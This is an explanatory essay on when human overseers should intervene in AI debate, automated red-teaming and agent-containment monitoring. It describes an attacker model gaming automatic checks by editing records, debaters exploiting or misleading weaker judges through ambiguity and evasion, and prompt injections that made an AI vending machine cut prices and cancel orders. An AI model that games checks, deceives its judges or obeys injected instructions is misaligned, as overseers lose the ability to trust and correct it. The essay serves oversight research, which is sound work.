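# When human overseers should hold back from intervening in AI-versus-AI processes

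## What counts as intervening in a process between AI systems

Several methods for making AI systems safer set one system against another. For example, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, an attacking model looks for ways to mislead a defending one, or an automated monitor watches another system work and stops it when it misbehaves. An *AI-versus-AI process* is any procedure in which automated systems act against or check each other and the result depends on their interaction.

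Researchers use such processes because people increasingly cannot check the work of AI systems unaided, a problem called scalable oversight. A person usually remains responsible for the process and can step in. That person is the *overseer*, and an *intervention* is anything the overseer does to change the process after it starts and before it finishes. If the process exists because the overseer could not check the work alone, it is unclear whether intervening will help or whether staying out is safe.

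### Three processes and their results

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, the other, Bob, answers Bali, and each looks for what is wrong with the other's choice. Debate relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would let a judge who knows less than either debater still pick the honest one. In a small first experiment, two programs competed to convince a weak image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the contest raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Nobody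 intervened in those exchanges, so the gain is evidence for debate itself but doesn't show how much harm an interruption would have done.

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. In *automated red-teaming*, a model carries out the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name that writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email, web page or file to trick an AI system that reads them. OpenAI used the model to attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. The attacks made the machine cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

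The result can be a list of such weaknesses or a more robust model. The more robust model comes from *self-play*, training in which systems improve by competing against each other. The technical paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The attacker receives a scenario, a goal and a place to plant its attack. It tries drafts on the defender and submits one, and automatic checks give it zero reward if the attack breaks the rules. The defender then continues from the point of the attack. Training rewards the attacker for a valid attack that succeeds, and the defender for resisting and still finishing its original task.

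*Containment* is a term from computer security. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, defines it as preventing the expansion of an incident. Security software can quarantine a malicious file or move an infected machine to an isolated network without waiting for a person. The idea also applies to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for automated monitors that watch an agent as it acts and either stop it or refer the case to a human. For example, if an agent that pays a company's bills starts sending money to an unknown account, a monitor can freeze the agent before the next transfer. The sole purpose of this process is to confine the threat, and its result, unlike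 a verdict, becomes less useful the longer it is delayed.

### Stop, steering, override and takeover

An overseer can intervene in any of these processes in four ways. A *stop* halts or pauses the process without replacing it. *Steering* changes the direction of the process while it keeps running. An *override* replaces the system's decision with the overseer's own. A *takeover* gives the overseer continuing control of the task.

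Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions along similar lines, using the example of a self-parking car. The driver may pause it while a group of preschoolers walks past, make it turn back sooner than usual to spare the ground around a tree, or take control and park it herself. Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they demand, with the pause at the bottom. He derived the ranking from psychological theory and did not test it. He also limits the word "intervention" to temporary acts after which the automation resumes, partly because lorry drivers who switch off a brake assistant that brakes too readily sometimes forget to switch it on again. That definition would exclude a permanent halt, the most drastic thing an overseer of AI systems can do, so "stop" has to cover permanent halts as well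 as pauses.

The holiday debate illustrates all four. Suppose the debaters have six statements, including their opening answers, and a trained model replaces the human judge, as Irving and colleagues suggest for cases where human time is too expensive. The traveller oversees the debate. Alice has proposed Alaska and Bob has proposed Bali, and Alice has objected that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali.

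If the traveller halts the debate now, she has stopped it, and she has no verdict, only an objection that Bob has not answered. If she merely pauses it, the two can pick up where they left off. If she asks "What about Hawaii?", she is steering. The question is sensible, since Hawaii is warm and an American needs no passport to go there, but it disrupts the debate. Debaters at their best follow a single line of argument, and under the paper's rules a debater who switches to a new destination loses. If she closes the debate and enters Alaska as the answer, she overrides the judging model, which might have ruled for Bali three statements later. If she dismisses both systems and works through flights and passport times on her own, she has taken over, and every further decision is hers, whereas the override settled only one.

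Two other things she does may shape the outcome more, but they are not interventions. The first is designing the debate, which includes choosing the number of statements and the instruction for picking a winner before it starts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise treats debate protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. The second is giving the verdict after the last statement. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), as in the original proposal, the judge rules on the finished transcript, so a ruling at that point completes the process. She would be overriding the process if she gave the same ruling three statements earlier.

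A *pre-set rule* is a borderline case of intervention. It specifies, before the process starts, when the process will stop and who or what will stop it. Writing the rule is part of designing the process. A person who carries out the rule partway through still stops the process, but she decided to do so before the exchange could influence her.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw these lines somewhat differently. They hold that a person exercises a form of corrective control by setting limits in advance and continuing to revise them in response to the system's behaviour, or by reading the logs once a week. But they add that only a person who can act before an output takes effect can change that output. All four interventions require a person in that position.

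In the other two processes the same acts look like this:

| | Automated red-teaming | Automated containment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The overseer halts the training run | The overseer shuts down agent and monitor together |
| Steering | The overseer changes the attacker's reward during the run | The overseer makes the monitor more sensitive while the agent works |
| Override | The overseer accepts an attack that the automatic check rejected | The overseer releases an agent that the monitor froze |
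| Takeover | The overseer writes the remaining attacks by hand | The overseer does the isolating by hand from then on |

The table does not include cases where a monitor freezes an agent automatically, because the freeze is part of the process and no human has intervened.

### What the overseer grasps at the moment of acting

Whether any of these acts helps depends partly on *situation awareness*, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels. The first is perceiving what is happening, which in the holiday debate means reading Alice's objection about the passport. The second is comprehending what it means, in this case that the objection, if true, rules out Bali. The third is projecting what will come next, in this case that Bob may have an answer. The traveller who enters Alaska at this point has reached the first two levels but not the third.

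The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people perform worse when they must act after a period of only watching automation. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) attributes this to a loss of situation awareness, which experiments have measured. She attributes that loss to poor displays, lapses of vigilance and declining mental engagement.

### Two opposing worries

Irving and colleagues designed their debate proposal around the worry that an overseer who knows less than the systems will spoil their exchange. The debate does not end when the human feels able to judge, because that feeling is unreliable. In their example, a traveller judges a debate about where to go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. After the opening answers, the traveller may think Bali is obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. Alaska looks right once Alice raises that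 problem, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. An overseer who overrides the debate at any of these points gets an answer that depends on when she intervened. The example is a thought experiment, so it can show how an early override goes wrong but not how often.

The mathematics of debate makes the same worry more precise. Let *H* be a check simple enough for the judge to carry out on a question *q*. A debate of one statement can establish that some argument *x* passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). Adding a reply from the opponent turns this into ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice has an argument that holds against every reply *y* Bob could make. Each further statement adds another quantifier. If the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, whereas a judge who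 checks one argument directly can settle only those in NP. An overseer who ends a long debate early therefore gets a shallower verdict, one that accounts for the replies made so far but not for those that could have followed. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy, and real debaters do not play perfectly.

Human judges also start with opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared people's beliefs before a debate with their judgments afterwards. According to its title, the people corrected themselves. The study did not interrupt the debates, so it is only indirect evidence about intervention, but someone who intervenes early presumably relies more on their uncorrected beliefs. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers need to understand both the system and the consequences of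 their own interventions. The traveller who asks about Hawaii, for example, may know a lot about holidays without knowing how her question affects a debate.

The opposite worry is that the exchange itself may go wrong and that only a person outside it is in a position to notice. In self-play, for example, Wallace and colleagues warn that an attacking model has many ways to "cheat", such as editing parts of the defender's record that no real attacker could reach. They guard against this with automatic checks and report that the checks work well. But where a check has a gap, the attacker is rewarded for a worthless attack, the scores look healthy, and nothing in the competition would correct the error.

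Zhu and Cai (2026) cite evidence in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that debates among several models drift from the original problem as they grow longer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents that have to work together may fail to share needed information or to ask for it.

Delaying containment carries its own risks. Partnership on AI's report ties the need for real-time detection to the stakes of an agent's actions and whether they can be undone, and a bank transfer or a deleted record may be impossible to recover. Security teams sometimes delay on purpose, diverting an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a system, to gather evidence. NIST warns that the intruder may use the time to gain further access or compromise other systems, and advises teams to consult their lawyers first. This advice concerns attackers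 in general, not AI agents, but delaying containment of an agent involves the same trade-off between gathering evidence and risking further harm.

Both worries can be justified for the same process because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The traveller can improve the answer by overriding it only if she knows something about passports or Bali that the systems have missed, but she can notice that the debaters have stopped talking about her holiday just by remembering the question.

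### Why "keep a human in the loop" does not settle the matter

The usual advice for risky automation is to keep a human in the loop. Baum and Laux show that this phrase covers two different roles. A person can be a gate, whose contribution the process needs to produce any output, or a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. An older scale of automation places these roles on neighbouring steps. At the first, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux object that the two steps differ in kind, because an inattentive human blocks everything at the first and lets everything through at the second.

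A human who judges a debate between AI systems acts as a gate, because the debate needs her verdict to reach a result. She is in the loop in the strictest sense, but she never has to intervene. A person watching a containment monitor acts as a switch, and contributes almost entirely by intervening or being ready to. "Keep a human in the loop" applies to both roles but doesn't specify what either person may do or when.

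European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which many lawyers read as requiring a gate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues list the powers a person should have under it, including the power to intervene, reverse, override and disregard, but this list contains no rule for using them. They also object that governance frameworks rarely address whether a person could meet such demands at each decision. Users who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop paying close attention to them. On Baum and Laux's account, such a user still acts as a gate but no longer oversees the agent.

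According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A human presence guarantees none of these conditions. Zhu and Cai make the same point about hardware and software controls, calling it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

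Holding back is different from being absent. Baum and Laux consider a person who watches closely and decides not to act. She doesn't change the output, but she would have prevented a defective one. The transcript of a debate is the same whether the traveller reads all six statements in silence or leaves the room, but a traveller who is reading can stop the debate if it drifts to the price of parkas.

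## Debate experiments in which the judge could ask questions

A judge who questions two debaters before they have finished is steering the debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether such questions help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges questioned the debaters in some debates and read a finished transcript in others, and were equally accurate in both. Most other debate experiments provide only indirect evidence, because they did not compare judges who could ask questions with judges who could not.

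### A story the judge could not read

Khan and colleagues needed a judge who knew less than the debaters, so they hid a text from the judge. They took questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They kept only those about science-fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, which few judges were likely to have read. Two copies of the language model GPT-4-Turbo read the story. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story.

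In one story, the narrator, Corrigan, meets Ildwar Gorb, who claims to come from an Earth-like planet. The debaters disagreed about whether Corrigan sees Gorb as a hero. One debater quoted Corrigan's suspicion of a scam and his curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Software marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story; without that check, a debater could have invented a plot to suit its answer.

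Each debate had three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, in at most 150 words per round. Khan and colleagues told them to open with their case, then criticise the other side's, then rebut the criticism. Each debater drafted 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

In *static* debates, the judge read all three rounds and then gave a probability for each answer. In *interactive* debates, the judge could also write a message after each of the first two rounds to raise a doubt or question either debater. Both debaters saw the message before they wrote again.

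Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people at $35 an hour, trained them, and dropped those who agreed least with the others or explained their answers poorly. Over four weeks, the remaining 21 made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They judged static debate, interactive debate and two versions of *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. No judge saw the same story twice or was told during the test whether their answers were right.

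### Equal accuracy with and without questions

Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate, and 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues describe the accuracy of static debate and interactive debate, in which the judge can ask questions, as "identical". This surprised them, because a judge can use questions to direct the debate towards whatever she is least sure about.

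The study found no benefit or harm from the judge's questions, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. If the 953 judgements were spread evenly over the four conditions, each had about 238. At 88% accuracy, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. This estimate is rough because the same judges and questions appear in every condition.

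Judges' accuracy also had little room to improve. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions from the same collection and estimated that ambiguous or faulty questions limit a judge's accuracy to about 92.5%. If that limit applied here, even perfect questioning could have added only four or five percentage points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

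The result still matters somewhat in practice, because interactive debates took judges extra effort with no measurable gain. Judges had to write their messages and then wait, typically 30 to 60 seconds, for each new round.

### Why the questions added so little

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong judgements from the debates and consultancies and labelled what had gone wrong in each, sometimes with several labels. In 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the debater on the correct side had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but the debater left it out or repeated an earlier quotation instead.

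A judge's question is a poor remedy for weak quotations, because the debater already had the story and a reason to find the best line in it. Suppose the judge of the Gorb debate wonders whether Corrigan changes his mind later in the story. She can ask, and a good debater will look for the passage. But she doesn't know what the story contains, so she is guessing at what to ask, and if the debater answers with another weak quotation, she is no better off.

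Some of the other errors look easier to fix with a question. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct debater did not respond adequately to the opponent's arguments, and in 9% the debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. A judge could have asked for a reply or a clarification. In 5%, however, the correct debater failed to address a question from the judge. These percentages combine static and interactive debates. Questions may therefore have prevented some errors and caused others, which would also leave accuracy unchanged.

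Another possible explanation is that the opponent, who has read the story, already asks what the judge would have asked, and asks it better. An experiment with a model as judge casts some doubt on this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing a single consultant and 77% of the time after a debate. But it did almost as well after hearing two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge gained little from their refutations. Either way, the judge benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both sides. A question that draws out one more refutation would then add little, and interrupting the exchange would do less harm than Irving and colleagues feared.

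The judge in the reading task also had nothing to contribute, because everything relevant was in the story and both debaters had read it. The traveller, by contrast, may know that she hates long flights, which neither Alice nor Bob can find out unless she tells them. Michael and colleagues similarly argue that, outside the laboratory, what a question means can depend on the asker's situation and goals, so the debaters may have to learn about these from her. They also warn that debaters could use such a conversation to talk her into a version of the question that works against her interests. Khan and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about the judge's messages when they give the debaters new information rather than ask them for more.

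### Questions put to a single consultant

Questions should matter more in consultancy, where nobody else challenges the model. Judges were right in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates. The advantage of debate was clearly significant in the static versions (p = 0.001) but only just significant in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). This may mean that the judges' questions improved consultancy and narrowed the gap.

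The design does not support that conclusion. Static debate had no questions, but in static consultancy GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and a human then read the transcript and gave the verdict. The two versions of consultancy therefore differ in whether a human or a model asked the questions, and neither shows what happens when nobody asks any. The difference between the two p-values also does not test whether the gap narrowed. Khan and colleagues saw no significant differences between the static and interactive versions, so they pooled them when analysing how much individual judges varied.

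Judges in consultancy struggled to question a well-informed adviser who might be hiding something. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Judges asked for evidence against the consultant's position, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant had none to give or was withholding it. Michael and colleagues saw the same problem with human consultants, who misled judges 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer, although careful questioning sometimes exposed them.

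Longer questioning may help somewhat. Khan and colleagues tested model judges with up to six rounds and found that accuracy rose with more rounds of consultancy but not of debate. They suggest that repeated questions made the judge less likely to agree with the consultant. However, each extra round also added arguments and evidence, so the questions may not have been the cause.

### Later comparisons with models as judges

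Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, and their debaters are far behind current models. Stronger debaters would probably choose better quotations, which would remove the most common error and leave judges even less to correct by asking questions. They might also be better at taking advantage of a judge's questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with human judges since.

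The comparisons with model judges are less favourable to questions. In one, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters in debates on 400 reading-comprehension questions, and several models then gave verdicts. None of the judging models became more accurate, and performance fell overall, which is the closest the study comes to finding harm. The limit of 150 words per round may be a reason, because a debater who answers a poor question has less space for evidence, but Khan and colleagues did not test this.

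In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran a small version of the experiment with the published code. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, and the debaters submitted their first draft instead of the best of 16. The judge was right on 33 of 40 questions in static debate and 30 of 40 in interactive debate. Fleming suggests that interaction may help only when debaters are more persuasive, but a three-question difference could easily be due to chance.

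Giving the judge another active role also reduced accuracy in a later experiment with two model judges. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the judges could check a limited number of facts with a reliable source, and this raised both judges' failure rates, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Unlike questioning a debater, checking a fact doesn't change what the debaters write next. But the result shows that giving the judge a little more power can make the verdict worse, even when the information the judge gains is true.

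Results from model judges may not carry over to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested both on the same kind of debate. The human judges became more accurate, while the models' results were mixed. Among models that had not been given an opinion in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. If people and models respond differently to finished debates, they may also respond differently to being able to ask questions.

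### Experiments that cannot isolate the effect of questions

Several experiments often cited as evidence that debate works differ in how much the judge could do. To measure how much the judge's questions contributed, the same experiment must include judges who can ask questions and judges who can't.

Michael and colleagues let judges speak in every debate. Their main experiment used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for highly capable future AI systems. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Earlier experiments with one or two turns of debate had found no significant benefit. Michael and colleagues suspect that theirs found one partly because judges could ask questions. But their debates could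 also run longer, and their judges, unlike the earlier ones, could not skim the story, so either of those differences may explain the benefit.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the opposite arrangement. The judges were models that could question a consultant but could only read a debate. Debate still led to better verdicts on all the tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. This suggests that having an opposing model helps a judge more than being able to ask questions, although the experiment did not test debates in which the judge could ask them.

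The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also could not ask questions. Each read one finished debate, written by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, about a development in science or technology such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but many judges started with wrong opinions, and debate corrected more people than it misled. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19 and climate change also sorted judges by their prior beliefs, and debate helped its human judges less. Both experiments compared debate with consultancy, so neither shows whether letting judges ask questions makes a difference.

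Elasky and Nakasako paired a stronger debating model with a weaker judging model, for example GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate did not meaningfully improve verdicts over a matched consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether a weaker model gives better training feedback to a stronger one after reading a critic's argument. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading the argument helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they are not, an overseer loses less by interrupting them.

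The experiments with a clear division between speaking and silent judges compare as follows:

| Experiment | Judges | Debates with questions | Debates without questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | Yes | Yes |
| Fleming | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | No | Yes |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | People and models | No | Yes |

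### Judges who ended the debate too early

Michael and colleagues also let their judges end a debate after any round and give a verdict. The rules allowed this, so the judges were not intervening from outside the process, but their mistakes still offer some evidence about stopping too soon.

A scoring rule discouraged judges from continuing indefinitely. The score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who stops at once scores −1 if *p* is 50% and 0 if *p* is 100%. Another round is worthwhile if the judge expects it to raise the first term by more than 0.05. In debates between humans, that term rose by an average of 0.09 per round, which exceeded the penalty, but in consultancies with humans it rose by only 0.01.

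In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge decided after a single round, before either side could refute the other. In another 8%, the judge ended the debate immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could respond to her new reasoning. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates, which leaves only about 24 errors, so these two groups together contain roughly eight debates. Michael and colleagues don't report how often judges stopped after one round and were right, so early stopping is a plausible but unproven cause of the errors.

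They propose requiring at least one more round after the first, and another after any change of mind. This pre-set rule would limit the judge when she is most likely to feel ready to decide. Khan and colleagues went further and fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to prevent debates from ending early. Of the sixteen judges who later answered a survey, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

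Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as the debate went on, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. A rule that ends debates early could therefore be better than one that prolongs them if the judge is easily confused.

### Whether a question reveals what would persuade the judge

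By asking a question, a judge can reveal to the debaters what she is looking for. If she asks whether Corrigan ever praises Gorb, a debater on the wrong side learns that quoting one admiring line out of context might be enough to win. None of these experiments tests whether questions make judges less accurate in this way, so the danger is conjecture, though there is evidence for some of the steps it would require.

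Judges reveal their opinions. When Khan and colleagues trained a judging model on Michael and colleagues' transcripts, they removed the judge's final message because judges often said in it which answer they were leaning towards. Under the rules, the debaters in those transcripts saw the judge's probabilities after each round, so they did not have to infer the judge's opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoided the problem by hiding the judges' prior beliefs from the debaters.

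Models also adapt to what they know about a judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models tended to prefer defending the position that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. However, the experiment did not test whether a debater with a fixed side can use a judge's question to mislead her.

Whether such adaptation harms the verdict may depend on whether there is an opponent. Khan and colleagues used a model to pick each debater's most persuasive draft. More selection improved the accuracy of debate verdicts more when the judge was the same model, so that the chosen drafts closely matched what the judge found persuasive, than when it was a different one. Both debaters became more persuasive, but the one with the correct answer gained more. In consultancy, where there is no opponent, greater persuasiveness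 made verdicts less accurate. If a judge's questions have a similar effect, she risks more by revealing her thinking to a lone consultant than to two debaters.

Training could weaken that protection. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning rewarded debaters for winning. This made verdicts on mathematical problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge, which was a weaker model. Debaters trained this way might use a human judge's questions more effectively than GPT-4-Turbo did in 2023, when nobody had trained it to win debates.

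The debaters can also influence the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper about a person questioning a single model, notes that the model's answers can steer what the person asks next. Any guarantee about the outcome therefore has to hold for every way the conversation might go. In the Gorb debate, a debater who keeps quoting Corrigan's insults will probably prompt questions about them, and the judge may never ask about the rest of the story.

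## Debate rules that limit what the human decides

The judges in those experiments read a whole debate and then decided which side was right. In the game Irving and colleagues had designed earlier, the debaters narrow a large disagreement step by step until they differ over one small claim, and the human judges only that claim. At each step, the opponent chooses which part to dispute. A judge who redirects the debate takes that choice away from a debater that knows more than the judge.

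Most research on such rules is mathematical and applies to intervention only by analogy. The exception is a series of debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. Some judges in those debates could step in, but there was no comparison group.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one claim

Suppose Alice claims there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The judge can tell whether a single number is prime but can't count the primes in a range. Alice has to split her total, so she says there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The judge checks that five and four make nine. If the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong, and Bob points to the lower range. Alice splits that into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob points to the second range. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Bob wins.

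Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for ranges far too large to list, where doubling the range adds only one more split. It also works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob disputes one half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. The debate ends when a debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

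Irving and colleagues hope that a debate using ordinary reasoning can come down to one step that a human can check. In one of their examples, a debater named Alice claims that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and names the lemma with the first mistake. The debate narrows to a single inference, which a judge who has never studied the subject can check. Alice can't keep moving her objection, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. They expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

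### What a redirection costs

Suppose Alice makes an argument of 1,024 basic steps, exactly one of which is false, and Bob knows which. Alice states what her argument has established by step 512, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this with the remaining 512 steps, then 256, and after ten halvings a single step is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge checks that step and finds it false. If the judge had instead picked a step at random, she would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. Had she picked a true step, she would probably have ruled for Alice.

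Smaller interventions also make the debate less likely to reach the false step, because once it enters a sound half, it can't go back. If the judge picks the half at random just once and leaves the other nine choices to Bob, the chance of reaching the false step falls to one in two. With three random choices, it is one in eight.

The judge may know something about the subject. If she picked the correct half 80% of the time, she would get all ten choices right in about 11% of debates, whereas an opponent who was right 95% of the time would do so in about 60%. The game exists because the judge is usually no better than Bob at locating the error, so she should redirect the debate only if she is better at it than he is.

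In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. They consider a circuit, a computation built from simple logical operations called gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, names one that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which total at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates, or 13 bits for 1,024 gates. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

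The 1,024-step example also depends on several assumptions:

- Bob can tell at every halving which half contains the false step. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he can't refute.
- Bob gains by exposing the error, so he has no reason to collude with Alice.
- Alice's statements keep the same meaning throughout, and a false conclusion always means that at least one half is false.
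- The judge can check a single step reliably.
- Only one step is false. If 100 were, a random choice would hit one about one time in ten, and redirecting the debate would cost much less.

### Ambiguity in the OpenAI debates of 2019

The assumption about fixed meanings caused trouble as soon as people tried the game. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report on debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a tricky physics problem stood in for capable AI systems, one arguing honestly for the correct answer and the other defending a wrong one. A typical problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

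Early debates had little structure, and dishonest debaters easily evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending to misunderstand them or replying with questions of their own. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and then changed the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

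The team then found better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even though the judges were very smart and motivated and spent about an hour on them. This is the closest the project came to testing steering, but the team published no accuracy figures for these debates and didn't compare them with debates where equally good judges stayed silent. The result therefore shows only that questions from a capable judge were not enough to make debate reliable, which is compatible with Khan and colleagues' later finding that such questions made no measurable difference.

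Next, the team introduced rules to narrow the debate. Each debater supported a position with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the debate continued on one disputed objection. These rules made evasion harder, but ambiguity became a serious problem because a debater had only 250 characters for a whole argument. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise, because the ice and the air together displace the same amount as before. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice with the air, depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

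A judge could ask which meaning the debater intended, and for a phrase with two meanings that might be enough. But she would first have to notice that "the iceberg" was the phrase to ask about, and she was judging precisely because she didn't understand the physics. Explaining one term also used up text and attention, and could introduce new ambiguities. And by the time she asked, the debater knew which half of the argument was under attack and could choose a meaning to protect it.

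### Cross-examination by the opponent

Barnes and colleagues adopted *cross-examination* as their solution, which lets a debater question an earlier version of its opponent. With AI systems, this means saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to it.

Their example uses the same false claim of nine primes up to 20. The dishonest debater says there are two primes "between 5 and 10", which is true only if 5 counts. The opponent asks the saved copy what "between" means. If the copy excludes 5, the claim is false, since 7 is the only prime left. If it includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice, because 5 also falls in another range. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

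In cross-examination, the opponent can ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless the opponent quotes it. This moves the power to challenge from the judge to the opponent, who understands the subject and knows which answer would expose the error. In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples but did not measure its effect on accuracy. Their human debaters couldn't copy themselves, so the team had to approximate the rule, for instance by replaying the debate from an earlier round when a debater gave an unexpected answer.

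Barnes and Christiano's follow-up, *Debate update*, describes two more rules that take decisions away from the judge. One is a pre-set rule that lets the debaters determine when to stop. A debater who wants to pursue a disputed point has to give up a small part of the score, and the debate ends when neither side is willing to do so.

The other rule lets a person contribute information without steering the argument. Debaters could ask a "question-definer" what the wording of the original problem meant. This person saw the debaters' questions but not the debate, so neither side had a chance to win them over. The traveller in the holiday debate could similarly tell Alice and Bob that she hates long flights, and leave the judging to someone else.

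### Flaws that neither debater can find

None of these rules helps if Bob doesn't know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call an argument *obfuscated* when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the flaw.

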